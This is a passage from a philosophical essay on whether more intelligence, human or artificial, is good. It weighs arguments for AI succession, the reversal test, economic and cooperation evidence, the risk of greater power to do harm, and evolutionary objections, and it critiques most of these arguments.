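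The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closer to valuing intelligence for itself. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2003), an interviewer asked him whether the expansion of human intelligence was an end in itself. He predicted that we will eventually "saturate" the matter and energy in our part of the universe with our intelligence, and added, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself." He expected this intelligence to turn matter into efficient computers as it spread, until the whole universe woke up. It might then decide whether the universe should go on expanding. "Woke up" suggests that the universe would have experiences, but the process Kurzweil described is organising matter to compute.

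Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up AI and other technology. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded it in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, try to ground the movement in physics. They start from a theory that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture usable energy and turn it into entropy, roughly disorder. Living things do this well, and do more of it by replicating. Intelligence helps them find new resources faster than evolution alone could. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow the "will of the universe". They have no particular allegiance to biology, and expect intelligence will have to leave it behind to reach the stars.

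In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI. Musk wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported, that their shared mission was "to make a sentient sun", understand the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". A news summary, *xAI Blasts Off*, says the sentient sun is presumably a fanciful name for advanced AI, part of a plan for solar-powered data centres in space. Musk's sentence leaves unclear whether the consciousness that reaches the stars will belong to machines, to people or to both. In any case, the last part of the mission requires consciousness, and it would fail if the data centres made brilliant calculations but nobody was aware of anything.

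### Why a direction is not a reason

In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) moved from prediction to approval in a single sentence. He said that we can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and that, in that case, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

David Hume complained about this kind of inference in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he observed that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Sutton's sentence needs an extra premise, perhaps that we should embrace whatever is inevitable. Few people believe this about their own death or the eventual death of the Sun. Courage may be a good way to face anything we can't avoid, but pride makes sense only if we have done something worth doing.

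In *Principia Ethica*, Moore criticised the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer's attempt to base ethics on evolution. According to Moore, Spencer sometimes wrote as if more evolved conduct was better simply because it was more evolved, and at other times seemed to think that pleasure was the good and that evolution happened to bring more of it. Moore objected that the survival of the fittest means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive, which need not be good. The biologist T. H. Huxley had already pointed out in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens.

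Effective accelerationists face the same difficulty. The universe "favours" some futures only in the sense that they are more probable. A wildfire also quickly turns usable energy into entropy, but that is no reason to start one. Jezos and bayeslord could answer that they want energy converted to "utility", which a wildfire does not provide. But that answer depends on a moral judgement about what is useful and to whom, which does not follow from physics. A reader who commented on their notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor were right about the soil chemistry, that would not justify refusing to treat her.

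The best reply is to give up the appeal to direction and defend the value of the minds themselves. One could argue that understanding, joy and love are good wherever they occur, that future minds could have far more of them than humans do, and that it would therefore be good if such minds filled the universe. This argument does not derive an "ought" from an "is", because it starts from a claim about what is good. Sutton made a related argument at a 2023 conference in Toronto, where, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some might deserve treatment more like that of citizens. If he is right, it is because of what the systems are like, regardless of whether anyone expected them to exist.

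If the case for succession rests on the value of the new minds, then whether succession is inevitable has no bearing on whether it is good. We should want wonderful minds even if they are unlikely to arise, and we should try to prevent cruel or empty ones even if we will probably fail. The case therefore depends on which minds succession would produce, and we can infer little about their other qualities from a trend towards greater intelligence.

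### Intelligence without experience

Intelligence might exist without consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. A system could in principle predict the weather, prove theorems and run a factory without experiencing anything. It is hard to say who would benefit from such a system's intelligence apart from the people who use it.

Sidgwick held that nothing is good without consciousness, and he applied this view even to beauty. He argued that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica*. He imagined a beautiful world and a world that was one heap of filth, with nobody to see either, and judged it better for the beautiful one to exist. A defender of unconscious intelligence could make a similar claim about a universe full of elegant proofs. But by the time of his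 *Ethics*, Moore had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness. This change matters because Moore was not a hedonist and had no theory that required him to make feeling a condition of goodness.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the worry to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a technologically advanced society, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything now on Earth, in which no being was conscious or had a welfare that mattered, and called it a "Disneyland without children". Ordinary competition might produce such a society. If conscious minds cost more to run than unconscious systems that do the same jobs, firms that replace them will save money, and their rivals will have to do the same.

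Jezos and bayeslord reply that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and that conscious minds will outcompete the rest. A LessWrong discussion, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, identifies this as a central point of disagreement, but rejects the accusation that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness. Jezos and bayeslord may be right, but they don't provide the evidence their claim needs. Philosophers usually define a zombie as something that behaves exactly like a conscious being but isn't conscious, so competition could not favour conscious minds over zombies. On a looser definition, zombies could behave differently, and consciousness might help an animal to learn or plan. But a machine might get the same benefit by other means.

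Some philosophers deny that feeling is what matters most. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's account of who counts as a full and equal member of society. For Rawls, a person needs a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. An AI with both could therefore be a person with claims of its own, even if it felt nothing.

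Suppose an AI agent with no feelings spends thirty years restoring a river. It drops one plan when it learns that a village would flood, keeps its agreements with farmers, and explains its objections when somebody breaks one. If a mining company then poisons the river, the agent's life's work has failed. One could say this is bad for the agent, much as it is bad for a dead novelist if her executor burns her last book.

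A follower of Sidgwick would say that the poisoning is bad for the fish and the villagers, and that the agent has lost nothing because it has no experiences. A thermostat also fails at its task if somebody leaves a window open, and we don't think this is bad for the thermostat. Unlike the thermostat, the agent can examine and change its aims, and the dispute is about whether this ability is enough to make its failure a loss. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have a good point when they say that we owe human beings more than pleasant feelings. We should respect a woman's choices even when we could make her happier by overriding them. But every human being we owe this respect can also feel, so human cases can't show that we would owe it to something that can't.

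Even if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, their argument gives little support to the idea that more intelligence is better. They say that an artificial person would need only roughly ordinary human competence, so greater intelligence would not make it more of a person. They also doubt that the two capacities will emerge as models improve, and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. A vastly more intelligent system that lacked them would not be a person on this account. And a duty to treat persons justly does not imply that the universe would be better with more persons in it.

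### Would better successors justify losing humanity?

Some people think it would be right for the new minds to replace us if they were conscious and lived well. The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take over from humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine.

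Faggella asks about consciousness and moral value, and intelligence matters to his question only as a way of spreading them. The torch metaphor also makes replacing people look like less of a loss than it is. A torch has no interest in staying alight, and its bearer loses nothing by passing the flame to another. People have experiences, children and plans to lose, and they are not holding consciousness on behalf of the universe.

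Vox replies that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who would trade people for unconscious machines, but a weaker one to Faggella, because his successors would also be valuable to themselves, and there might be many more of them. A reply to him would need to explain why the people who are here first should have any special claim.

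*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, is the most careful argument for replacement. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant quality humans have, including consciousness, and that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. He then asks what we owe future generations.

Most people think it would be wrong to keep polluting for a small economic gain if future people would suffer badly from it. They think this even though a different policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer would not have existed without the pollution. If the gain would otherwise be worth having, our reason for giving it up must be that whoever comes to exist should have a better life, not that particular people would be better off. Shiller saw no principled way to accept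 this and deny that we should also greatly improve future lives when doing so requires a fairly small sacrifice from us.

Shiller argued that human lives are far from the best possible, since people age, fall ill and treat one another cruelly. If the same land and energy could support artificial creatures with much better lives, he concluded, the "good and decent thing" would be to let humanity die out and make room for them. He ruled out force and suicide. Instead, each generation might be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He would not forbid anyone to have children, and he allowed that we might keep a few small human communities for diversity.

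Shiller judged the successors by how well their lives go. Intelligence is one trait they might have, along with kindness, good humour and health, and it counts only if it improves their lives. If we could create either contented beings of average intelligence or brilliant but miserable ones, the contented ones would be the better choice by his reasoning. His argument therefore gives no reason to replace people with minds that are merely smarter.

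He considered the objection that we should improve humans instead. He answered that evolution did not make human bodies easy to repair, so improving them may be harder than building new minds, and that humans would still need far more food and space than those minds. His answer is reasonable if developers can give a new mind exactly the character they want. He assumes they can, but this remains unclear. A mistake in that character would be very hard to reverse once humans were gone.

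Shiller's case is weakest in its claim that existing people would lose fairly little. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagined that everyone alive would live out a normal lifespan but no more babies would be born. He thought many people would then lose motivation for much of what they do, from cancer research to politics, because they count on others to continue it. If he is right, people would lose a great deal by learning that their generation was one of the last, even if nobody physically harmed them.

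In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher gives Shiller a possible answer. He argues that human-like artificial beings could also continue our projects after we die, so creating them might make our lives more meaningful. A scientist might be content for a machine to finish her work. A couple who longed for grandchildren would be much less likely to accept a machine as a substitute, and it is couples like this who would have to give something up under Shiller's proposal.

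Other critics deny that we should always swap what we have for something better. *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong essay, describes an artificial forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, no mosquitoes, and wolves that never attack anyone. Its author would love such a forest but would not want it to replace every natural one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, and not merely to maximise the amount of value. A mother would not exchange her son for a cleverer and happier boy, even if she did not believe her son was better.

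Shiller calls attachment to our own species a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. In a 2015 quarrel, Google's co-founder Larry Page likewise accused Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Bernard Williams had already replied to this charge in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined fair-minded and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us, and thought it proper to ask anyone who agreed with them which side they were on. Loyalty to our species does not excuse cruelty to other species or to artificial minds, but people can refuse to help with their own group's disappearance without oppressing anyone else.

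Another critique, *Why I am not a successionist*, compares replacement to a story in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might well have better lives than the chimpanzees did, but the chimpanzees still had grounds for complaint, whereas a llama that was never born would have had none. This suggests that existing individuals have claims that merely possible ones do not. Future people can still matter on this view. If they are going to exist, we owe them a decent world, but we do not owe it to possible artificial minds to die out so that those minds can exist.

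The cosmic view also gives a reason to keep humanity. If intelligence spreads among the stars, the Earth is a tiny share of the available resources, and leaving it to humans would take almost nothing from the new minds. Shiller's calculation looks worse for humanity because he considers one crowded planet, but Faggella and Kurzweil are thinking about the whole universe, so they should find it easy to leave the Earth to humans. In an interview for Faggella's series, The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that the worthy successor might be a wiser civilisation, with AI as a tool that helps people think more clearly. That would give the successionists some of what they want without requiring humanity to disappear.

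### What would change minds

Discoveries about consciousness would give several of these people reason to change their views. If scientists showed that no digital computer can have experiences, Faggella and Shiller would lose the premise their arguments depend on, and Kurzweil's waking universe would not be conscious. If instead they found good evidence that some AI systems enjoy their existence, Sidgwick's followers would have to count those systems' good equally with anyone else's. Jezos and bayeslord's position would be harder to defend if unconscious systems kept outcompeting conscious ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would be less affected, because they have tried to make personhood independent of this question. They would have more reason to change their minds if it turned out that nothing can really care about its aims, or revise them for reasons, without feeling.

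Besides consciousness, Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* asks whether the successors would be distinct individuals and whether they would have art and curiosity. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them, but it might never write a song. If highly capable systems dropped every interest that did not serve their main goal, people who care about these traits would have much less reason to welcome them as successors.

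A treaty that kept every country from building superintelligence for several decades would count against Sutton's prediction, but not against his claim that designed minds are something to be proud of. Evidence that such minds tend to be cruel or indifferent would weaken only that claim.

People who object on behalf of those already alive could accept that the new minds were conscious, happy and kind, and still refuse to make way for them. They would be more likely to agree if Danaher turned out to be right about how people feel, and most people, after living alongside artificial offspring for a generation or two, freely chose to have only artificial offspring themselves.

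## The case from results

Most people who want more intelligence in the world want it for practical benefits, such as a cure for a relative's cancer or better teaching for their children, and they expect smarter people and machines to provide these sooner. For them the value of intelligence is instrumental, so it should be judged by what it has done and is likely to do.

### Ng and LeCun

In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, Ng credits past progress to smarter and better-educated people. Ng also points out that intelligence has always been expensive because people need years of care and training. For example, somebody has to feed, raise and train a future doctor for decades. If progress has depended on scarce intelligence, and AI is about to make intelligence cheap, we can expect a lot more progress. Ng names climate change as one of the problems it would help with.

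The history is less clear than this suggests, because becoming better educated is different from becoming smarter. Schools mostly teach what somebody else has already worked out. A girl who learns to boil her drinking water may reason no better than her grandmother, who never learned to. Much of the progress Ng has in mind could therefore have come from spreading knowledge to more people. This doesn't ruin his argument, since somebody first had to discover germs, and AI can spread knowledge too. But giving a billion people an ordinary AI tutor might do more good than building a much cleverer machine.

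Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects AI to amplify human intelligence by giving everyone a staff of AI assistants, some of them smarter than the person they work for. In a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he blamed "all the mistakes that humanity makes" on a lack of intelligence or knowledge, so he thinks making people smarter can only help. He compared AI to public education, books and the internet, which he called "a good thing, intrinsically". But the reason he gave, that they help people share knowledge, is instrumental.

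LeCun's favourite comparison for AI is the printing press. The press made books cheap, so more people learned to read, and he credits it with the Enlightenment, modern science and the American and French revolutions. He also says it led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, but doubts that anyone today would call its overall effect negative. He is probably right, though the people who died in the wars of religion got few of the benefits, which went mainly to people born much later. Printers also sold whatever readers would buy. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for hunting witches, was first printed in the 1480s and went through many editions.

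LeCun points to the Ottoman Empire to show what Europe would have missed without printing. He says the empire banned printing in Arabic for 200 years, partly to protect the scribes' business. Historians disagree about whether the sultans ever issued such a ban, and the two regions differed in many other ways. The comparison is some evidence that cheap books helped Europe, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

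LeCun's recent forecasts are more modest than the comparison with the printing press might suggest. At a summit in India, reported in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he cited economists who expect AI to add perhaps 0.6% a year to productivity, or output per hour of work, which would compound to about 20% over thirty years. He called it "a political question" whether everyone would share in the gains. In an earlier speech to the United Nations, transcribed in SVGN's *By amplifying human intelligence, AI may bring not just a new industrial revolution*, he said that AI could represent the world's cultures only if the underlying models were free and open source and people trained them together in data centres around the world. Despite his enthusiasm for intelligence, LeCun thinks its benefits depend on who can use and change it.

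### Cowen's challenge

In August 2023, Tyler Cowen challenged people who think that more intelligence will be bad for humanity, asking on Marginal Revolution whether they also believe that more stupidity would be good. He then asked whether more cheap energy, land, people, capital or innovation would be bad. He noted that few of generative AI's many critics recommend stupidity.

Cowen worries more about cheap energy than about AI, but he suspects that anyone who wants to hold back both will end up holding back most innovation. He asks what else we could add to the world that would do better, if intelligence does more harm than good. He concludes that anyone who thinks it does has to be "a pretty big pessimist" whatever happens with AI.

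This challenge is useful because some objections to AI are really objections to any large increase in human power. A person who makes one of those should say so, and should probably worry about fusion reactors too. The challenge is less effective against someone with a narrower fear. A person can favour cheap electricity and oppose cheap bombs without being a pessimist about energy. Likewise, they can want better-educated doctors and still object to a machine that designs viruses.

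### The reversal test

Cowen's question about stupidity resembles a test that the philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed seventeen years earlier in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They imagined a safe and affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people expected such a treatment to do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord suspected that this expectation came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the one we already have.

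In one of the studies they cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Some of the customers already had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it.

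The test for detecting this bias goes as follows:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as human intelligence, that a person thinks would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the person about changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that this would be bad too, ask them to explain why we can't improve on the present amount.
4. If they have no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

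We can see why the third step is fair by imagining a hilly landscape where east means more intelligence, west means less, and higher ground means better consequences. Most places are on a slope, so a small step in one direction or the other leads uphill. Someone who says that both directions lead down is claiming that we happen to be on a hilltop. We might be, but that would be quite a coincidence, so they should be able to explain how we got there.

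One explanation Bostrom and Ord consider is that evolution gave us the best amount of intelligence, as it probably did with the size of the heart relative to the body. But human brains evolved when food was scarce, birth was more dangerous and nobody had to read, so the best amount then may not be the best amount now. Another explanation is that the difficulty of changing may outweigh the benefit. The United States might be better off with the metric system but still be right not to switch. Bostrom and Ord reply that a society would pay for new school curricula once and benefit from greater intelligence permanently.

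An opponent could also object that raising intelligence is risky because it might have unexpected effects. Bostrom and Ord answer that these effects might be good, and that smarter people would be better at protecting themselves against pandemics and other threats. Some philosophers think we have no duty to create people with better lives, or to turn ourselves into very different people. But almost everyone would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint. Bostrom and Ord argue that if losing a little intelligence would be bad for us, we need some reason to deny that gaining a little would be good.

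They then extend the test with a story. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Doctors develop a gene therapy that permanently raises everyone's intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they have ever been unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would pour poison into the water to prevent this. If we would welcome the extra intelligence in this case, we should also welcome it where the water was never poisoned. The story is a good answer to people who object to the drawbacks of change, because the people in it have to act to avoid becoming smarter.

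### Why the test is weaker for AI

The townspeople in this story become smarter themselves, whereas a company that builds an AI model adds a new system to the world and leaves everyone as clever as before. The opposite of adding AI is having less AI, not making people less intelligent. Many critics would welcome less AI. They think more would make things worse and less would make things better, so they are not claiming that the current amount is best, and the reversal test gives us no reason to suspect them of status quo bias. Cowen's challenge seems harder to answer because he asks about intelligence in the aggregate, which treats human minds and machines as amounts of the same thing.

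Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a small brain, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music and humour, and would have missed a great deal by voting no. But suppose a second proposal would let another tribe, with modern minds, move into the valley. Several kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago and only ours is left, so a sensible *Australopithecus* could vote for the first proposal and against the second.

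Speed matters as well. A wheat field might do better with a fifth more rain over the year but be ruined if all the extra rain fell in one night. The reversal test compares amounts, so a person who fears a sudden increase in machine intelligence can pass it by saying that the same increase would be welcome over fifty years. Bostrom and Ord count such worries as transition costs, which they expect to be temporary. This is reasonable for a change to school timetables, but some transitions do permanent damage.

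In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord say that the test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large. A small increase in intelligence from an arbitrary starting level is unlikely to pass a point where further increases make things worse, but a very large one may well pass several such points and leave the world worse off. People who look forward to superintelligence are proposing a very large increase, so the test is weakest in the case most important to the present debate.

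Ownership can also change the answer. Bostrom and Ord assume that everyone can afford the treatment. If only the directors of the water company could get it, the other residents might reasonably object without wanting anyone to become less intelligent. In an addendum to his post, Cowen noted that some people might want more intelligence "in different hands or at different times". He disagreed, saying that we are "remarkably fortunate" in the present combination of parties and opportunities, but he gave no argument for this, so his challenge does not address objections to the particular companies building AI or to the pace of their work.

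There is also reason to think that either more or less intelligence might make things worse, at least for now. A cook who thinks her soup would be worse with either more salt or less is not biased, because she has been tasting and adjusting it. People similarly adjust their institutions to the intelligence around them. Banks make their security just good enough to stop today's thieves, and teachers set essays that today's students can't easily fake. A sudden improvement in everyone's ability to cheat would make these arrangements work worse, even if people eventually replaced them with better ones. This argument supports giving people time to adjust, but not keeping intelligence at its present level forever. Clarke (2016) also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

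### Evidence from growth and cooperation

Whether more intelligent societies do better is an empirical question. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2012) compared economic growth in fifty countries from 1960 to 2000 with their pupils' scores on international maths and science tests. In countries that scored one standard deviation higher, income per person grew up to about 2 percentage points faster each year, which is enough to double a country's income relative to the lower-scoring countries in about 35 years. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average pupil and one who beats 84% of the others. Once Hanushek and Woessmann took test scores into account, extra years of schooling made no clear difference to growth.

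Rich countries can afford better schools, so growth might cause high scores rather than result from them. To check, Hanushek and Woessmann looked at immigrants in the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in high-scoring countries earned more than those who had gone to school in low-scoring ones. Among immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools, earnings did not vary in this way with the home country's scores. This is good evidence that schools teach skills that employers pay for, because the immigrants schooled abroad and those schooled in America came from the same cultures and worked in the same economy.

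The test scores are weaker evidence about economic growth, because many of the pupils took the tests late in the period studied. A fourteen-year-old tested in 1995 could not have contributed to the economy of 1965. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) compared scores with growth in later years, when the pupils had had time to start work, and found a much weaker relationship. The tests also measure what pupils have learned in maths and science, which is related to intelligence but also depends heavily on their teachers.

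Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested intelligence more directly in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning and put the higher and lower scorers into separate groups. People in each group then played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more in a given round by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperating therefore pays only if you expect to meet the same partner again and want to keep their trust.

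Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the higher scorers gradually came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation among the lower scorers declined. In another version, the experimenters lowered the chance of each round being followed by another with the same partner from three in four to one in two, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The more intelligent players were better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them and at sticking to it, but they were apparently no kinder than the others.

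This is encouraging for neighbours, colleagues and trading partners, who expect to deal with one another for years, but less so for anyone whose partner can safely walk away. A clever swindler who will never see his victim again does not have this reason to be honest.

The economist Garett Jones uses experiments of this kind in *Hive Mind* (2015) to explain why one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages within a country, while one extra point of average IQ goes with about 6% higher income between countries. Jones thinks the difference arises because intelligent people benefit those around them. They save more, which gives other workers better tools, and they cooperate more and vote for better economic policies. If he is right, people gain from having intelligent neighbours even if they are no cleverer themselves, which is what defenders of more intelligence most need to show.

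The data on national IQ are poor. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who published the best-known collection in 2002, had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Some of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and put the average IQ at about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. By Jones's figure, a 12-point gap would correspond to a doubling of income, so errors of this size could badly distort the results.

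Even if the scores were accurate, it would be unclear whether higher IQ makes countries richer or prosperity raises IQ scores. Malnutrition, disease and poor schooling all lower test scores, and all are more common in poor countries. In many countries average scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Some of the relationship between IQ and income must therefore exist because prosperity raises scores. Jones may still be right about the benefits of intelligent neighbours, but the experiments are better evidence for this than the national averages are.

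### Recent results from AI

AI has begun to produce results of its own. In January 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved a problem about factorials that Paul Erdős had left open. They had little human help, and a computer could check every step of the proof. AI systems proved much harder theorems later in the year. LeCun told his audience in India that today's language models mostly retrieve information, though he made a partial exception for code and some mathematics. Since a model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has found, that exception now looks more important than his general claim.

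In biology, Google DeepMind published AlphaGenome in *Nature* the same month. The model takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how changing a single letter would affect gene activity. It matched or beat the best existing models on nearly all of 26 tests. Researchers can use these predictions to decide which of a patient's thousands of mutations to investigate first.

These are different kinds of benefit. The proof about factorials may never have a practical use, so anyone who counts it as a benefit probably values understanding for its own sake, as Ross did. AlphaGenome could help cure people, but only after laboratories have tested its predictions and somebody has developed a treatment, which usually takes years. Much of the case for AI still rests on expected benefits, although expecting them is much more reasonable than it was a few years ago.

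### More power to do harm

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu drew the opposite lesson from scientific progress. They agreed that greater intelligence would speed up science, but worried that science also gives people more power to do harm, and that our moral character has changed much less than our technology. They thought making people smarter could therefore do more harm than good unless we also found ways to make them morally better.

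The argument depends on harm being easier than help. Persson and Savulescu point out that almost anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, while very few of us will ever get the chance to save that many. Better technology increases the number of people one person could kill. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If a thousand people know how to make one, probably none of them would release it, but if ten million know how, we should expect about ten who would.

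This argument does not imply that intelligent people are worse than others or that most people are bad, which makes it hard for LeCun to answer. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are fundamentally good and that bad people will not have better technology than good people, so it will be "my good AI against your bad AI". That might be enough against spam or propaganda, where a defender can miss some of it without serious harm, but not against a virus that spreads by itself, because the attackers need to succeed only once.

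But Persson and Savulescu understate how much good science can do. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it, and that campaign saved more people than any murderer has ever killed. Eradication, though, took many thousands of people and years of cooperation between governments, while a small group might be able to start a new epidemic. More intelligence therefore makes us safer only if it helps defenders more than attackers, and this may differ between fields such as computer security and biology.

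The philosopher John Harris objected that thinking better is a way of becoming morally better. A man who despises another race because of a false theory about it may stop when he learns that the theory is false. This does happen, but some people know all the relevant facts and do terrible things anyway. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo became more dangerous by recruiting trained scientists, who made the nerve gas that its members released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

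Persson and Savulescu acknowledge a difficulty with their remedy. If we need new ways to improve people's morals, we will need good science to find them, and greater intelligence would help. Delaying gains in intelligence might therefore delay moral improvement too. Their argument is still a serious objection to the idea that more intelligence can only help, because it is consistent with nearly everything Ng and LeCun say about progress but leads to a different conclusion.

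### Klotz's evolutionary challenge

Klotz takes a much longer view and argues that general intelligence has not yet proved to be a good way for a species to survive. Besides the horseshoe crab, he compares us with crocodilians, which have lasted about 250 million years, sharks, which have lasted more than 400 million, and nautiloids, which have lasted about 500 million. Cyanobacteria, which have no brains, have lasted roughly three billion years.

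He also looks at mass extinctions. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago wiped out about three quarters of all species. The survivors tended to be small animals that ate many different foods and could shelter underground or in water, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. The mammals that survived were small and had modest brains, and mammal brains grew larger only afterwards. In studies of living animals, birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given year, but large-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they have fewer young and take longer to raise them.

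Klotz's most troubling point is that humans have invented new ways to destroy themselves. Our species took around 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks this danger comes with general intelligence itself, because anything able to understand and change the world is also able to wreck it. An AI that did exactly what its makers wanted could still pose the same danger.

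The comparisons are less damaging than they look, because Klotz matches a single species against whole groups of species. The sharks alive today belong to hundreds of species, most of them far younger than 400 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts only a million years or two. *Homo sapiens* is young compared with other species, but not unusually so. Primates as a group go back more than 55 million years, but most of them don't have general intelligence in Klotz's sense, so we can learn little about it from the group's age.

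The basic problem with Klotz's evidence is that only one living species has general intelligence of the relevant kind, and it has not yet either died out or lasted a long time. Mass extinctions don't supply the missing evidence, because no species that went through them could have seen an asteroid coming. Klotz admits this, and also that we hear only about the simple lineages that survived, not the countless others that died out. Comparing those survivors with humans is like judging the effects of smoking from one healthy smoker of ninety-five and one healthy non-smoker of twelve.

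Traits other than general intelligence can also endanger their owners. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive and may have helped cause a global ice age. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they depended on in winter. Three years later only 42 were left. Humans, unlike the reindeer, have at least a chance of predicting such a result and acting to prevent it, though Klotz is right that we have developed dangerous technologies faster than ways to control them.

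Survival is also a poor measure of worth, as Klotz partly accepts. If bacteria lived unchanged on one planet for three billion years, while people on another lived for one million years, raised families, wrote music and then died out, most of us would think the second planet had the better history. Survival matters to us mainly because of what happens while we survive. That is still a strong reason to value it, and a technology that cut human history short would have to offer extraordinary benefits in return.

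### Reasoning from past results

Ng's claim that intelligence has driven progress is about human intelligence. People take about twenty years to raise, need food, sleep and company, and have to live among others who can refuse to work with them. No one person can do the thinking of a million others. The best evidence from growth and cooperation comes from people in these conditions, and it supports the view that societies usually gain when many of their members learn more and reason better. AI systems don't share most of these conditions. They might do even more good as a result, since a tutor that never sleeps can teach more children, but evidence about humans isn't enough to show that they would.

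Even if intelligence had only ever produced good results, we still wouldn't know how much of it to want. Penicillin has saved millions of lives, but nobody concludes that more penicillin always makes the world better. Doctors ask who needs it and how much, and they worry about prescribing too much because careless use breeds resistant bacteria.

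## The case that its worth depends on the ends it serves

A chemist who knows how to make medicines usually knows how to make poisons too, and it seems odd to call her knowledge good before learning which she plans to make. Many philosophers have similarly thought that intelligence in general is good when it serves good ends and may otherwise be worthless or worse. Someone who holds this view can accept most of what Ng and LeCun say about progress, since their examples are mostly of people using intelligence well.

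### Plato, Aristotle and Kant

In Book VII of *The Republic*, Plato compares intelligence to eyesight. Some teachers of his day claimed to put knowledge into their pupils' souls, as if giving sight to the blind. Plato's Socrates replies that the soul already has the power to learn and that a teacher has to turn it in the right direction. His example of a mind facing the wrong way is the clever rogue, who sees exactly how to get what he wants and is "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness".

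If that is right, a rogue does more harm as he becomes cleverer, and his neighbours would be safer if he were dim. But Socrates doesn't think the rogue has a bad mind. If someone had freed him in childhood from the pull of food, drink and similar pleasures, he would have seen the truth as keenly as he now sees his opportunities.

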